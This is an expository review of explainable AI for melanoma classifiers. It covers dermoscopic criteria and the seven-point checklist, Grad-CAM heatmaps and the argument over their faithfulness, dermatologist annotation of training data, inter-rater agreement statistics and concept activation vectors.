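# Dermatologist-like and concept-based explanations for melanoma classifiers

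## Dermoscopic criteria, melanoma classifiers and what heatmaps leave out

Melanoma is a cancer of melanocytes, the skin's pigment-making cells. It is rarer than other skin cancers but spreads more readily and is often fatal when found late (Sonune, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*). An early melanoma can look much like a nevus, or benign mole. To tell them apart, dermatologists use dermoscopy, examining the lesion through a lighted magnifier that shows structures invisible to the naked eye.

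Researchers have also built classifiers that label dermoscopic images as melanoma or nevus. Most give a diagnosis without explaining it. A few explain it in terms dermatologists already use, by naming the structures that count for or against melanoma and marking where they lie. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system of this kind and tested it with 116 clinicians. Such an explanation may be wrong about what the classifier used, or may be accurate and still not help the doctor.

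### The criteria and how dermatologists add them up

A dermoscopic criterion is a named structure or pattern that counts as evidence for or against melanoma. The table lists seven that suggest melanoma. The descriptions follow *Dermoscopy of early melanomas* (Tognetti, Cartocci and colleagues, 2021), and the points come from a scoring system explained below.

| Criterion | Points | What the dermatologist sees |
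|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 2 | A mesh of lines that vary in colour, thickness and spacing, spread unevenly over the lesion, partly grey |
| Blue-whitish veil | 2 | An irregular blue patch under a whitish haze, like ground glass |
| Atypical vessels | 2 | Blood vessels of two or more shapes (dots, hairpins, corkscrews, irregular lines), or milky-red areas |
| Irregular streaks | 1 | Brown to black lines or finger-like projections at the edge, of uneven length and thickness |
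| Irregular dots and globules | 1 | Sharp-edged, round to oval, brown to black spots of varying size, unevenly scattered |
| Irregular blotches | 1 | Several dark areas without inner structure, or a single one lying off centre |
| Regression structures | 1 | White scar-like patches or fine blue-grey "peppering", usually where the lesion is flat |

Most of these entries describe an irregular version of something that harmless moles also have. A nevus can have a pigment network, dots (under 0.1 mm) and globules (larger than dots). According to *Assessment of Basal Cell Carcinoma Using Dermoscopy and High Frequency Ultrasound Examination*, the dots and globules in a nevus share one size, colour and shape and are arranged symmetrically. In melanoma they differ from one another and tend to gather at the edge. A dermatologist who records "atypical network" is therefore judging how irregular the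 network is, which matters when a classifier outputs the same words.

No criterion appears in every melanoma. Tognetti and colleagues asked 106 experienced dermatologists to look for these features in 268 early melanomas, chosen because experts found them hard to distinguish from an atypical nevus. Depending on the part of the body, the dermatologists saw an atypical network in 72% to 81% of evaluations, a blue-whitish veil in 34% to 41%, and atypical vessels in 10% to 29%. Melanomas on the chest, abdomen and sides showed the fewest features.

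Dermatologists therefore have to combine criteria, which they can do in several ways. In pattern analysis, the classical method, the reader examines the lesion's overall arrangement (a net, a field of globules, a uniform colour, a starburst), looks for local irregularities, and reaches a verdict without calculating a score. The seven-point checklist assigns points to the same observations. According to *Seven Point Checklist*, by De Rosa, Russo and colleagues, its developers published the method in 1998 after testing the criteria on 117 melanomas and 225 atypical nevi. A criterion earned two points if its odds ratio was above five, meaning the odds of melanoma were more than five times higher with the criterion than without it. The three major criteria in the table passed that mark, and the four minor ones earned one point each. A total of three or more makes the lesion suspicious. In the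 original test, that threshold had a sensitivity of 95% (the share of melanomas it caught) and a specificity of 75% (the share of nevi it correctly cleared).

In an invented example, a man has a brown patch on his back. The network's lines become thick and grey on the left side, which gives two points. A cluster of black dots of different sizes near the upper edge adds one point. The dermatologist finds no veil, streaks, blotches, regression or visible vessels. The total is three, so the dermatologist should suspect melanoma. Without the dots, the score would be two and the lesion would be classified as a nevus, although its network would look just as odd.

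That sort of near miss is one reason for the checklist's 2011 revision. In *Seven-point checklist of dermoscopy revisited*, Argenziano (2011) noted that the older algorithms had been shown to work mainly on clear-cut melanomas, and tested a lower threshold on lesions closer to those seen in current practice. De Rosa and colleagues explain that a single criterion is enough to meet the revised threshold. In the 2011 study, eight dermatologists read images of 100 excised melanomas, 100 excised nevi and 100 nevi that doctors had only monitored.

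| Method | Melanomas recommended for excision | Monitored nevi left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern analysis | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Checklist, threshold three | 77.9% | 85.6% |
| Checklist, lower threshold | 87.8% | 74.5% |

The lower threshold detected about ten more melanomas in a hundred but also led to the removal of about eleven more harmless moles. The standard threshold's sensitivity was also far below the 95% reported in 1998. The readers and the lesions both differed, so the gap has no single cause, but it suggests that the criteria separate melanoma from nevus less cleanly on difficult lesions than the original figures imply. A classifier that uses the same criteria may have the same limit.

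Dermatologists describe lesions both with metaphors (veil, network, peppering) and in plainer terms. Chanda and colleagues mostly used the plainer terms, such as "thick reticular or branched lines", "grey patterns" and "polymorphous vessels". With one exception, each of their criteria for nevi implies that distinct melanoma features are absent, as in a lesion with only one pattern and only one colour. Explaining a benign diagnosis therefore consists largely of saying that nothing is wrong, which is hard to outline on an image.

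### How a classifier reaches a diagnosis, and how Grad-CAM draws a heatmap

Early programs for skin lesions measured properties that engineers had chosen, such as asymmetry, border irregularity and variation in colour. Convolutional neural networks, which have since become the usual image classifiers, learn which properties to use. They pass the image through many layers of small filters. The early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to larger arrangements. A final step combines the results into a score for melanoma, which a cut-off turns into a diagnosis. During training, an algorithm adjusts the filters over thousands of labelled images until the scores fit the known diagnoses.

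Ordinary training doesn't include labels for features such as streaks or veils. The network will use anything in the images that correlates with the diagnosis, including cues unrelated to the disease. Chanda and colleagues give rulers and surgical skin markings as examples.

A heatmap is the common attempt to see what such a network relied on. It colours the image by how much each region influenced the output. The method in the main studies of melanoma explanations is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. It starts from the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids known as feature maps. Each map records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. For every map, Grad-CAM calculates how much the melanoma score would change if the values in the map rose slightly (the gradient), and averages this over the map to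 get a single weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

heatmap = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ)

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the feature maps and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. Software enlarges the result to the size of the photograph and usually colors areas of strong influence red or yellow and areas of weak influence blue.

Heatmaps made this way are coarse. ResNet50, the model that Chanda and colleagues used, reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a final grid of seven by seven cells. Each cell covers a block 32 pixels across, so it cannot separate a single dot from the pigment network around it. Summing the feature maps also removes the distinction between the patterns they respond to. If one of the 2,048 maps in ResNet50's final convolutional layer responds to streaks and another to the tick marks of a ruler, both end up in the same red patch.

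### Four terms for judging a classifier and its explanations

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Plain accuracy misleads when one diagnosis is much more common than the other. About 22% of the lesions in Chanda and colleagues' training set were melanomas, so a program that labeled them all as nevi would be right 78% of the time while missing every melanoma. Its sensitivity would be 0% and its specificity 100%, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

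The Dice coefficient measures the overlap between two sets, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets). It is twice the number of shared items divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. If a dermatologist lists network, streaks and regression, and a classifier outputs network, streaks and veil, they share two items and the coefficient is (2 × 2) / (3 + 3), or 0.67. The same calculation works for regions, with pixels as the items. If the dermatologist outlines 100 pixels and the heatmap covers 300, including all of those 100, the coefficient is 200 / 400, or 0.5. A low value can therefore mean that the heatmap was in the wrong place, or only that it covered too large an area.

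An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what the model used, and plausible to the extent that it looks right to an expert, whether or not it is faithful. An explanation can agree well with a model's outputs without being faithful. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice in which a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she discusses, so a second model that uses race could reproduce many of the predictions and "explain" them by a factor that the first model never used.

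Overlap with experts is easy to measure, but it does not prove that a heatmap shows what the classifier used. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues compared five kinds of heatmap for melanoma classifiers with the regions that two dermatologists considered relevant. Grad-CAM agreed best with the dermatologists. However, the researchers concede that their experiment could not establish whether the heatmaps and the dermatologists' choices reflected the same features. They also warn that some heatmap methods act as edge detectors and produce much the same picture whatever the network has learned. This is a serious problem in dermoscopy because an irregular border is real evidence for melanoma, so a heatmap that only traces edges would seem to show that the classifier had used that evidence.

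A heatmap's disagreement with experts is just as ambiguous. In 2022 researchers found that seven heatmap methods located abnormalities on chest X-rays less well than human experts did, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. A heatmap that highlights the wrong place may misrepresent a good model, or it may accurately show that the model relied on the wrong thing.

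### The argument over heatmaps

Suppose a classifier labels a lesion as melanoma and the heatmap highlights its lower left part. The dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there and assumes that it drove the diagnosis. The network may have responded to that feature, to a shade of brown, or to some texture for which dermatology has no name. Chanda and colleagues use this case to show that a heatmap gives only a location and leaves the dermatologist to supply the reason. They call this missing step the "interpretability gap". It encourages confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. If the highlighted region contains nothing a dermatologist recognises, the reader has no clue to the reason. If it contains both a genuine criterion and a ruler, the reader cannot tell which of them mattered.

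Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explainable AI in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but they grant that a single pixel has no meaning of its own. When a heatmap highlights the area around a kidney, nobody can be sure that the model recognised a kidney. They contrast this with health records, where a flagged glucose value means the same thing to the doctor as it does in the data. The case for dermoscopic criteria is, in effect, that they might give explanations of skin images a similarly clear meaning. A dermatologist can check a claim such as "atypical network, upper left" against the lesion and reject it if it is wrong.

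Rudin opposes training an opaque model and explaining it afterwards, whether by heatmap or another method, at least where the stakes are high. She argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the original model unnecessary, and that any other explanation is wrong somewhere, without the user knowing where. This argument fits a second, simpler model built to imitate the first. It fits Grad-CAM only loosely, because Grad-CAM computes its map from the network's own gradients instead of imitating the network. Her other argument applies directly to Grad-CAM. She shows that heatmaps of a dog photograph look essentially the same for the correct label, "Siberian husky", and for "transverse flute", so they cannot give the reason for either label.

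Her remedy is to build models that people can understand from the start. She argues that this need not reduce accuracy, but her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables. For images, she claims only that some forms of interpretability can be added without losing accuracy. In melanoma diagnosis, the nearest equivalent is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts the criteria and then computes the diagnosis from those predictions alone. By her standard, a program that attaches the names of criteria to a finished classifier has the same problem as a heatmap. Its words are probably more persuasive than the heatmap's colours.

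Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) had similar worries but drew a different conclusion. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, they judged that current explainability methods were unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or protection against bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommended rigorous validation, on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve those goals, and cautioned against requiring explainability for clinical use.

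Chanda and colleagues agree that thorough validation is important but do not think it is enough. They argue that clinicians remain responsible for the diagnosis and need explanations without the interpretability gap to form justified trust in a reliable system, which should improve diagnoses. Cinà and colleagues add that validation and explanation are not alternatives, since every medical model should be validated and an explanation can expose a clinically absurd model before anyone spends money on a trial. Their point seems right, but it supports explanations for developers more than explanations at the bedside. Chanda and colleagues' argument depends on a prediction about how doctors behave, and in their own trial the explanations raised confidence and trust but did not significantly improve accuracy compared with the AI's diagnosis alone. At least on accuracy, this result makes Ghassemi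 and colleagues' position stronger than Chanda and colleagues allow.

Even when an explanation names a dermoscopic criterion, a dermatologist can check only part of it by looking at the image. She can confirm that the pigment network in the upper left is atypical, but not that the classifier's diagnosis depended on it.

### How rare explanations by criteria have been

Hauser, Kurz and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in skin cancer recognition*, found 37 studies from 2017 to 2021 that applied explanation methods to images of skin cancer. Nineteen simply applied an existing method to their classifier. Only three measured people's performance and confidence when they used the explanations.

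Chanda and colleagues re-examined the 29 studies in that review that used dermoscopic images. By their count, 27 explained the classifier after the fact, most often by retrieving similar images (seven studies), by class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM (seven), or by Grad-CAM itself (five). The other two used concepts, human-understandable properties that a model represents, but they analysed whole datasets and did not explain the diagnosis of individual lesions, so a doctor could not have used either for a single patient.

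A later review, *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024), found 26 papers from 2019 to 2024 on skin cancer classifiers with explanations. Seventeen used image-based explanations, seven of them Grad-CAM. Eight gave textual explanations built on concepts familiar to dermatologists, compared with two in the earlier review. Some papers did both. The reviews used different searches and categories, so the increase may not reflect a trend. The same Heidelberg research group also contributed to both reviews and to the 2024 system, so the counts are not independent.

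Medical imaging shows a similar imbalance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations. Thirty-seven used methods that score regions or features by importance, and six used concepts. Grad-CAM alone appeared in 20. The median study had ten clinicians. Many classifiers come with no explanation. *Interpretable multimodal fusion for skin lesion classification using dermoscopic images* (2026) compared its method with earlier work on HAM10000, a public collection of about 10,000 dermoscopic images, and found that most of the comparable studies offered none.

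The most likely reason is that Grad-CAM takes less work. It is available in common software libraries and needs no labels beyond the diagnosis. A classifier that names criteria needs training images in which dermatologists have already identified those criteria, and Chanda and colleagues had to recruit 14 specialists to annotate 3,611 images for their system.

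## How dermatologists' criteria become training labels

A dermatologist labels each image by recording which criteria are present and sometimes outlining them. Training then pushes the classifier to reproduce these labels, along with any of the dermatologist's errors and personal habits.

### Public collections with criteria labels

Two early collections, PH2 and Derm7pt, are small. PH2 holds 200 dermoscopic images from a hospital in Matosinhos, Portugal: 80 common nevi, 80 atypical nevi and 40 melanomas. According to the University of Porto, which helped build it, an expert dermatologist graded the pigment network and the dots and globules as typical or atypical, and recorded whether streaks, regression areas and a blue-whitish veil were present. Derm7pt, available from Simon Fraser University's *7-point criteria evaluation Database*, has over 2,000 images labeled for the seven checklist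 criteria, but that total includes ordinary photographs as well as dermoscopic images.

In both collections, a criterion's label applies to the whole image, so a classifier can learn that an image contains streaks, but the label doesn't show where they are. Chanda and colleagues also thought the collections were too small. An earlier system that used both had only 1,023 lesions with criteria labels. These included too few rare types, such as blue nevi, and too few lesions on the face, palms and soles, where dermatologists apply different criteria.

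The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which runs the largest public archive of dermoscopic images, added labels for the locations of structures in 2018. One task in its competition that year was to predict where five structures lay: pigment network, negative network (pale lines around darker patches), streaks, milia-like cysts (small whitish spots) and globules, including dots. *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* (Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2019) reports 25 entries for this task and 159 for diagnosis.

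The results were poor. *Segmentation of Skin Lesions and their Attributes Using Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes the best entry, which reached a Jaccard index of 47.3% on 1,000 test images, equivalent to a Dice coefficient of 0.64. This means the predicted and labelled regions shared just under half of the area they covered together. *Dermoscopic Image Analysis for ISIC Challenge 2018* (2018) describes another entrant's network, which overfitted its training data. It scored between 0.62 and 0.78 for the five structures on its training images but only 0.40 on validation images.

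Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, think the labels were probably the cause, because a single clinician produced them for all 2,595 annotated images. That is plausible, but thin structures are also hard to score well on, because a predicted streak a few pixels to one side of the labelled one may not overlap it at all. Another drawback of the labels for melanoma is that "pigment network" covers both typical and atypical networks, and only an atypical one earns points on the checklist.

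### The 2024 annotation of HAM10000

Chanda and colleagues built a larger set from all the biopsy-confirmed melanomas and nevi in HAM10000, a total of 3,611 images of 1,981 lesions. One of their 14 dermatologists labelled all the images, and each of the other 13 labelled between 200 and 300 lesions, so every lesion had at least two annotators.

The annotators chose from a fixed list of 18 criteria, ten for melanoma and eight for nevi. Chanda and colleagues compiled the list in German from published criteria used in pattern analysis and revised it after comments from the annotators and from dermatologists in a pilot study. A panel of dermatologists then approved it, and two more dermatologists approved the English translation. Seven of the melanoma criteria apply anywhere on the body. The right-hand column below gives the nearest entry in the seven-point checklist, though the matches are approximate.

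| Melanoma criterion in the 2024 list | Nearest checklist criterion |
|---|---|
| Thick reticular (net-like) or branched lines | Atypical pigment network |
| Off-centre area without structure, in any colour except skin colour, white and grey | Irregular blotches, blue-whitish veil |
| Grey patterns | Regression structures (peppering) |
| White lines or white area without structure | Regression structures (scar-like patches) |
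| Polymorphous vessels | Atypical vessels |
| Pseudopods (finger-like projections) or radial lines along part of the edge | Irregular streaks |
| Black dots or globules near the edge | Irregular dots and globules |

The other three are for special cases: parallel lines on the skin ridges of palms and soles, pigment that invades the openings of hair follicles on the face, and pigment that extends beyond the scar of an earlier excision.

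Four of the nevus criteria have counterparts among the melanoma criteria. For example, radial lines around the whole edge support a diagnosis of nevus, while the same lines along only part of it support a diagnosis of melanoma. Three more describe the lesion's overall appearance: one pattern in one colour, a symmetrical combination of patterns or colours, or an asymmetrical combination with no melanoma criterion. The last criterion is "melanoma simulator".

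For each image, the annotators saw the confirmed diagnosis, picked the criteria that explained it, and outlined the region where each one appeared. Chanda and colleagues counted a criterion as present if any annotator had picked it. They merged the outlines using a rule based on how much information the merged region lost relative to the originals. They set aside 200 lesions for testing, half of them melanomas, and divided the rest into 1,460 for training and 321 for validation. The annotations are public.

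Taking the union of the dermatologists' criteria keeps findings that one of them missed, but also keeps individual mistakes. If one annotator explains a nevus by "only one pattern and only one colour" and another by "symmetrical combination of patterns", the image receives both labels, although at most one can be right about the patterns. A lesion with three annotators will also tend to collect more criteria than a lesion with two, even if both lesions show the same features.

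Researchers who want to avoid false positives instead require dermatologists to agree. In *Comparative Dermoscopic Analysis of Melanoma In Situ Versus Thin Invasive Melanoma*, two dermatologists checked images for 16 features, and a feature counted only if both saw it.

### Choosing criteria after learning the diagnosis

Chanda and colleagues told the annotators the diagnosis because a dermatologist who mistook a melanoma for a nevus would have explained the wrong disease, making the annotation useless for training. But a dermatologist who knows the diagnosis may look for criteria that justify it.

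Even when readers aren't told the diagnosis, they may reach one from their overall impression and then look for criteria that fit it, as Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues (2016) suggest in *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma*. Their study asked readers for criteria but not for a diagnosis, to limit this effect. Telling annotators the diagnosis and asking them to explain it encourages this.

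The damage is probably greatest for nevi with suspicious features, which are common. In the 2003 consensus study *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions*, Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues found that experts recorded an atypical network in 77% of their evaluations of melanomas and 27% of their evaluations of benign lesions. For irregular dots and globules, the figures were 75% and 36%.

Suppose a melanoma and a nevus have equally thick, uneven networks. The melanoma's annotator picks "thick reticular or branched lines". The nevus's annotator has to explain why the lesion is benign, which thick lines don't help to do, so she picks "symmetrical combination of patterns" and doesn't label the network. The classifier is then trained to predict "thick lines" for one lesion but not the other, although their networks are similar. It can only do this by using other differences between the images, and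 to the extent that it does, its "thick lines" output becomes another score for melanoma.

The list itself encourages this because its nevus criteria, apart from "melanoma simulator", rule out distinct melanoma features. An annotator who followed it strictly could not record a nevus with such a feature. How often annotators left out a feature they had seen is unknown. Chanda and colleagues could estimate it by having dermatologists label a sample of the same images without the diagnosis. Blind labelling is feasible, since the 106 dermatologists who described early melanomas for Tognetti and colleagues were not given the diagnosis.

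### The melanoma-simulator label

A melanoma simulator is a benign lesion that looks like a melanoma. The term does not describe a structure. Unlike the other criteria, it makes sense only to someone who already knows that the lesion is benign, so a dermatologist who is still making the diagnosis cannot use it as evidence.

One annotator chose it for most of the nevus images. Chanda and colleagues don't identify this person, but it was probably the dermatologist who labelled the whole collection, since there were roughly 1,500 nevi and nobody else saw more than 300 lesions. The choice is understandable because doctors usually biopsy a mole because it worries them, so a set of only biopsied nevi will contain many that resemble melanoma.

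Under the union rule, one annotator was enough to assign a label. "Melanoma simulator" became a label on most nevi, and it was the trained model's most common reason for diagnosing a nevus. Many clinicians in the later reader study disagreed with it. Chanda and colleagues call it a mistake that humans wouldn't make, but that description is a little unfair because the model had learned it from a dermatologist. Requiring two annotators to agree would probably have removed most of these labels.

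### How well dermatologists agree on a criterion

Requiring agreement has its own cost, because dermatologists often disagree about individual criteria. Researchers usually measure this with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two dermatologists give the same answer on 70 of 100 images, and chance alone would produce 50 matches, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.4. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

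In their 2003 study, Argenziano and colleagues had 40 experienced dermoscopists examine lesions over the internet. Carrera and colleagues ran a larger web-based study through the International Dermoscopy Society, with 130 readers of varied experience and 477 lesions. They reported an intraclass correlation, which has the same end points as kappa but is not interchangeable with it. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (2022), Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues compared five dermatologists at two Madrid hospitals. Kentley and colleagues used 20 experts, five per image, and sorted their answers into broad groups.

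| Study | Readers and material | Measure | Network | Streaks | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argenziano and colleagues | 40 experts, 85 lesions | Kappa | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Carrera and colleagues | 130 readers, 477 lesions | Intraclass correlation | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues | 5 dermatologists, 200 images | Kappa | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Kentley and colleagues | 20 experts, 248 images | Median kappa, broad groups | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

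The figures from Carrera and colleagues are the lowest, and their readers had the hardest task. Most of the lesions were difficult, and the readers could skip the tutorials and viewed the images on whatever screens they had. The network figure from Kentley and colleagues is the highest partly because their category includes every kind of network, so a reader who saw a typical network and one who saw an atypical network would count as agreeing.

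Using a single annotator does not solve the problem, because experts are not always consistent with themselves. When the experts in the 2003 study re-examined 20 of the lesions, their agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.63 for network, 0.63 for streaks and 0.72 for regression. Individual experts ranged from almost perfectly consistent to close to chance. PH2 and the ISIC 2018 labels each depend on one person's judgment, as does much of the 2024 set.

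The most encouraging result is from *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features* (Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues, 2024), which found good to excellent agreement for 14 of 31 features, with a score of 0.91 for peppering. Kentley and colleagues used the same experts and images but found a kappa of only 0.46 for the regression group, which consists of peppering and scar-like areas. Much of the gap is probably due to Liopyris and colleagues' use of Gwet's AC, which tends to give higher values than kappa when a feature is rare and most readers agree that it is absent. Agreement is also unlikely to be as high for ordinary lesions, because specialists had submitted these images as clear examples of a feature.

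Dermatologists agree more on the diagnosis than on the reasons for it. In the 2003 study, kappa for diagnosis by pattern analysis was 0.55, higher than for any single criterion in the table. Readers in the study by Carrera and colleagues agreed more about a lesion's general disorder (0.43) than about an atypical network (0.21), and marked disorder was also the stronger sign of melanoma. Disorder is hard to show in explanations that mark regions, because it is a property of the whole lesion. The 2024 list has no melanoma criterion for disorder.

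The clinicians in Chanda and colleagues' reader study also differed widely in how they used the 2024 list. When clinicians worked without AI and did not know the diagnosis, the criteria that two of them chose for the same image had a mean Dice coefficient of 0.28, about the same as the overlap between clinicians and the model. For comparison, two lists of three criteria with one in common would score 0.33. Some pairs presumably disagreed about the diagnosis, so they would have had few criteria in common.

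Kentley and colleagues tried to collect more labels at lower cost through a phone app. Its users, many of them medical students, made 139,731 judgements on whether an image contained dots, globules, lines, a network, regression or vessels. The analysis excluded users who scored below 83% on check images. The remaining users typically agreed well with the majority opinion of five dermatologists, with median kappas from 0.71 to 0.84. An app could therefore label large collections cheaply, but only in broad groups that omit the distinction a melanoma classifier needs most, between regular and irregular structures.

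### Two vocabularies

Dermatologists use two competing vocabularies, metaphoric and descriptive. Descriptive terms combine simple shapes, colours and positions, so the metaphoric "starburst" becomes radial lines or pseudopods around the whole edge. In 2016 the International Dermoscopy Society tried to reconcile the two vocabularies in a published consensus, which listed 31 specific features of melanocytic lesions in nine groups.

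The choice of criteria affects which labels researchers can combine. PH2 has a label for a blue-whitish veil, but the 2024 list has no exact equivalent. It includes structureless blue areas that lie off centre, but has no obvious entry for a veil across the middle of the lesion. The checklist's "regression structures" criterion covers both grey patterns and white areas, which the 2024 list separates. Converting one set of labels into the other would require either guesswork or a dermatologist to look at the images again.

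The choice of terms also affects who can understand the explanation. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their mostly descriptive terms could alienate clinicians who learned metaphorical ones. They suggest standardising the terms or consulting expert boards when drawing up a list.

### Labels from image-text models

Dermatologists' labels are slow to collect, so some researchers now use models to label images instead. An image-text model learns from captioned pictures to place an image and a fitting phrase close together in one numerical space. Software can then measure how close a new image is to a phrase such as "erythema" (redness) and convert that into a probability that the image shows it.

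MILK10k, a newer collection of paired dermoscopic and close-up images, has labels of this kind. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that they come from MONET, an image-text model trained on medical literature. The ISIC Archive lists seven groups of concepts: ulceration or crust, hair, vessels, erythema, pigmentation, gel or other fluid, and skin markings such as pen ink. The hair, gel and ink labels help identify images in which a classifier might rely on something other than the lesion. But there are no labels for pigment network, streaks or regression, so the dataset's labels cannot be used to train a model to give the explanations that Chanda and colleagues' system gives.

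There is little evidence about how accurate these concept scores are. Practical Dermatology's *Multimodal "Toolkit" Enhances AI Detection of Skin Lesions* reports that pigmentation scores were higher on average in melanomas and nevi than in other diagnoses, and that average erythema scores were highest in inflammatory lesions and basal cell carcinomas. A dermatologist would expect these averages, but they don't establish how often the score for an individual image is right. That would require a comparison with expert labels. More than 95% of the cases have a diagnosis confirmed under the microscope, but this doesn't verify the concept scores.

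Other researchers extract concepts from text. Wermelinger and colleagues had a language model convert written captions into labels for 48 visual concepts, most of them for ordinary skin photographs. They warn that the method can treat an unmentioned feature as absent. A caption that mentions only a brown patch would then produce dozens of negative labels that no doctor gave.

In *DermoGPT*, Ru, Yan and colleagues (2026) come closer to dermoscopic criteria. They assembled 211,243 skin images and prompted Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to describe them, using the seven-point checklist for the dermoscopic images. Specialists revised the project's test material line by line before two dermatologists rated samples of it, giving mean scores between 3.88 and 4.60 out of 5. The scores therefore do not measure how accurate the model's uncorrected checklist labels are.

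## Adding criteria to a classifier trained without them

Most melanoma classifiers learn from diagnoses alone, because criteria labels are scarce and slow to collect. Researchers who want criteria from such a classifier have three main options. They can look for each criterion in the network's internal activity, rebuild the network's last step so that the diagnosis depends on criteria scores, or use a model trained on both images and text to name the criteria. A doctor might read the same sentence in all three cases, such as "melanoma, with irregular streaks", but the connection between the streaks and the diagnosis varies greatly and is sometimes almost absent.

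### Finding a direction for streaks

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers called activations. A layer with 1,000 activations represents each image as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues proposed treating a human concept as a direction in that space and named this direction a concept activation vector.

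To find the vector for streaks, a researcher needs the trained network, a set of images with streaks and a set without. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. She then fits a linear classifier, which places a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The vector is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the activations from images with streaks. The network doesn't change, and the images can come from outside its training data.

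The vector allows two calculations for a new lesion:

presence = v · a + b

influence = ∇h · v

Here a is the lesion's list of activations, v is the vector (scaled to length one), and b is a constant that makes the presence score zero at the boundary. The melanoma score is h, and its gradient ∇h gives how fast h changes as each activation increases. Presence measures how far the lesion lies on the streaks side of the boundary. Influence measures how fast the melanoma score would change if the activations moved slightly in the streaks direction.

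For example, a layer might have only two activations, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −2. A lesion with activations (3, 1) then has a presence score of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 − 2 = 0.6, so it falls on the streaks side. If its gradient is (2, −1), the influence is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, and a step of 0.1 towards streaks would raise the melanoma score by about 0.04. A second lesion with a gradient of (0.5, −1) has an influence of −0.5, so the same step would lower its melanoma score.

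Kim and colleagues summarise a concept's influence across all images of one diagnosis with the TCAV score ("testing with concept activation vectors"), the share of those images in which the influence is positive. If streaks raise the melanoma score in 80 of 100 melanomas, the TCAV score is 0.8. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each influence, so 80 tiny effects give the same result as 80 large ones.

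The method always produces a vector, even when the pictures meant to represent the concept are chosen at random. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues typically refit the vector 500 times, against different random comparison images, and accept a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5. They also sort new pictures along the vector to check what it represents. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest.

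Streaks and melanoma tend to occur together, a problem that is hard to avoid in dermoscopy and that neither check handles well. If most of the images with streaks are melanomas and most of those without are nevi, the boundary may separate melanomas from nevi instead of separating images with streaks from images without them. That boundary would be easy to find because a network trained on diagnoses already separates the two diagnoses. Moving along the vector would then raise the melanoma score almost by definition, and consistently enough to pass the significance test. Choosing the images so that both sets contain the same share of melanomas would reduce the risk.

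### The first test on skin lesions

Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, applied the method to a network from the RECOD lab at the University of Campinas in Brazil. The lab had trained it on 9,640 images to distinguish melanomas, nevi and seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless growths. Lucieri and colleagues took their criteria labels from Derm7pt and PH2. They fitted each vector 20 times on different samples and compared the results with 50 vectors fitted to random labels.

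With Derm7pt, the linear classifiers for every criterion beat the random baseline on held-out images, though the researchers concede that the accuracies "might not seem very high". PH2 has only 30 images with streaks and 25 with regression structures, and many of its classifiers did little better than chance. The researchers left out any PH2 criterion whose classifier was less than 55% accurate.

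The concepts influenced the classifier's scores in the directions expected from textbooks. A typical pigment network and regular dots and globules raised the nevus score. An atypical pigment network, irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, regression structures and a blue-whitish veil lowered the nevus score and raised the melanoma score. Lucieri and colleagues concluded that the classifier uses disease-related concepts correctly.

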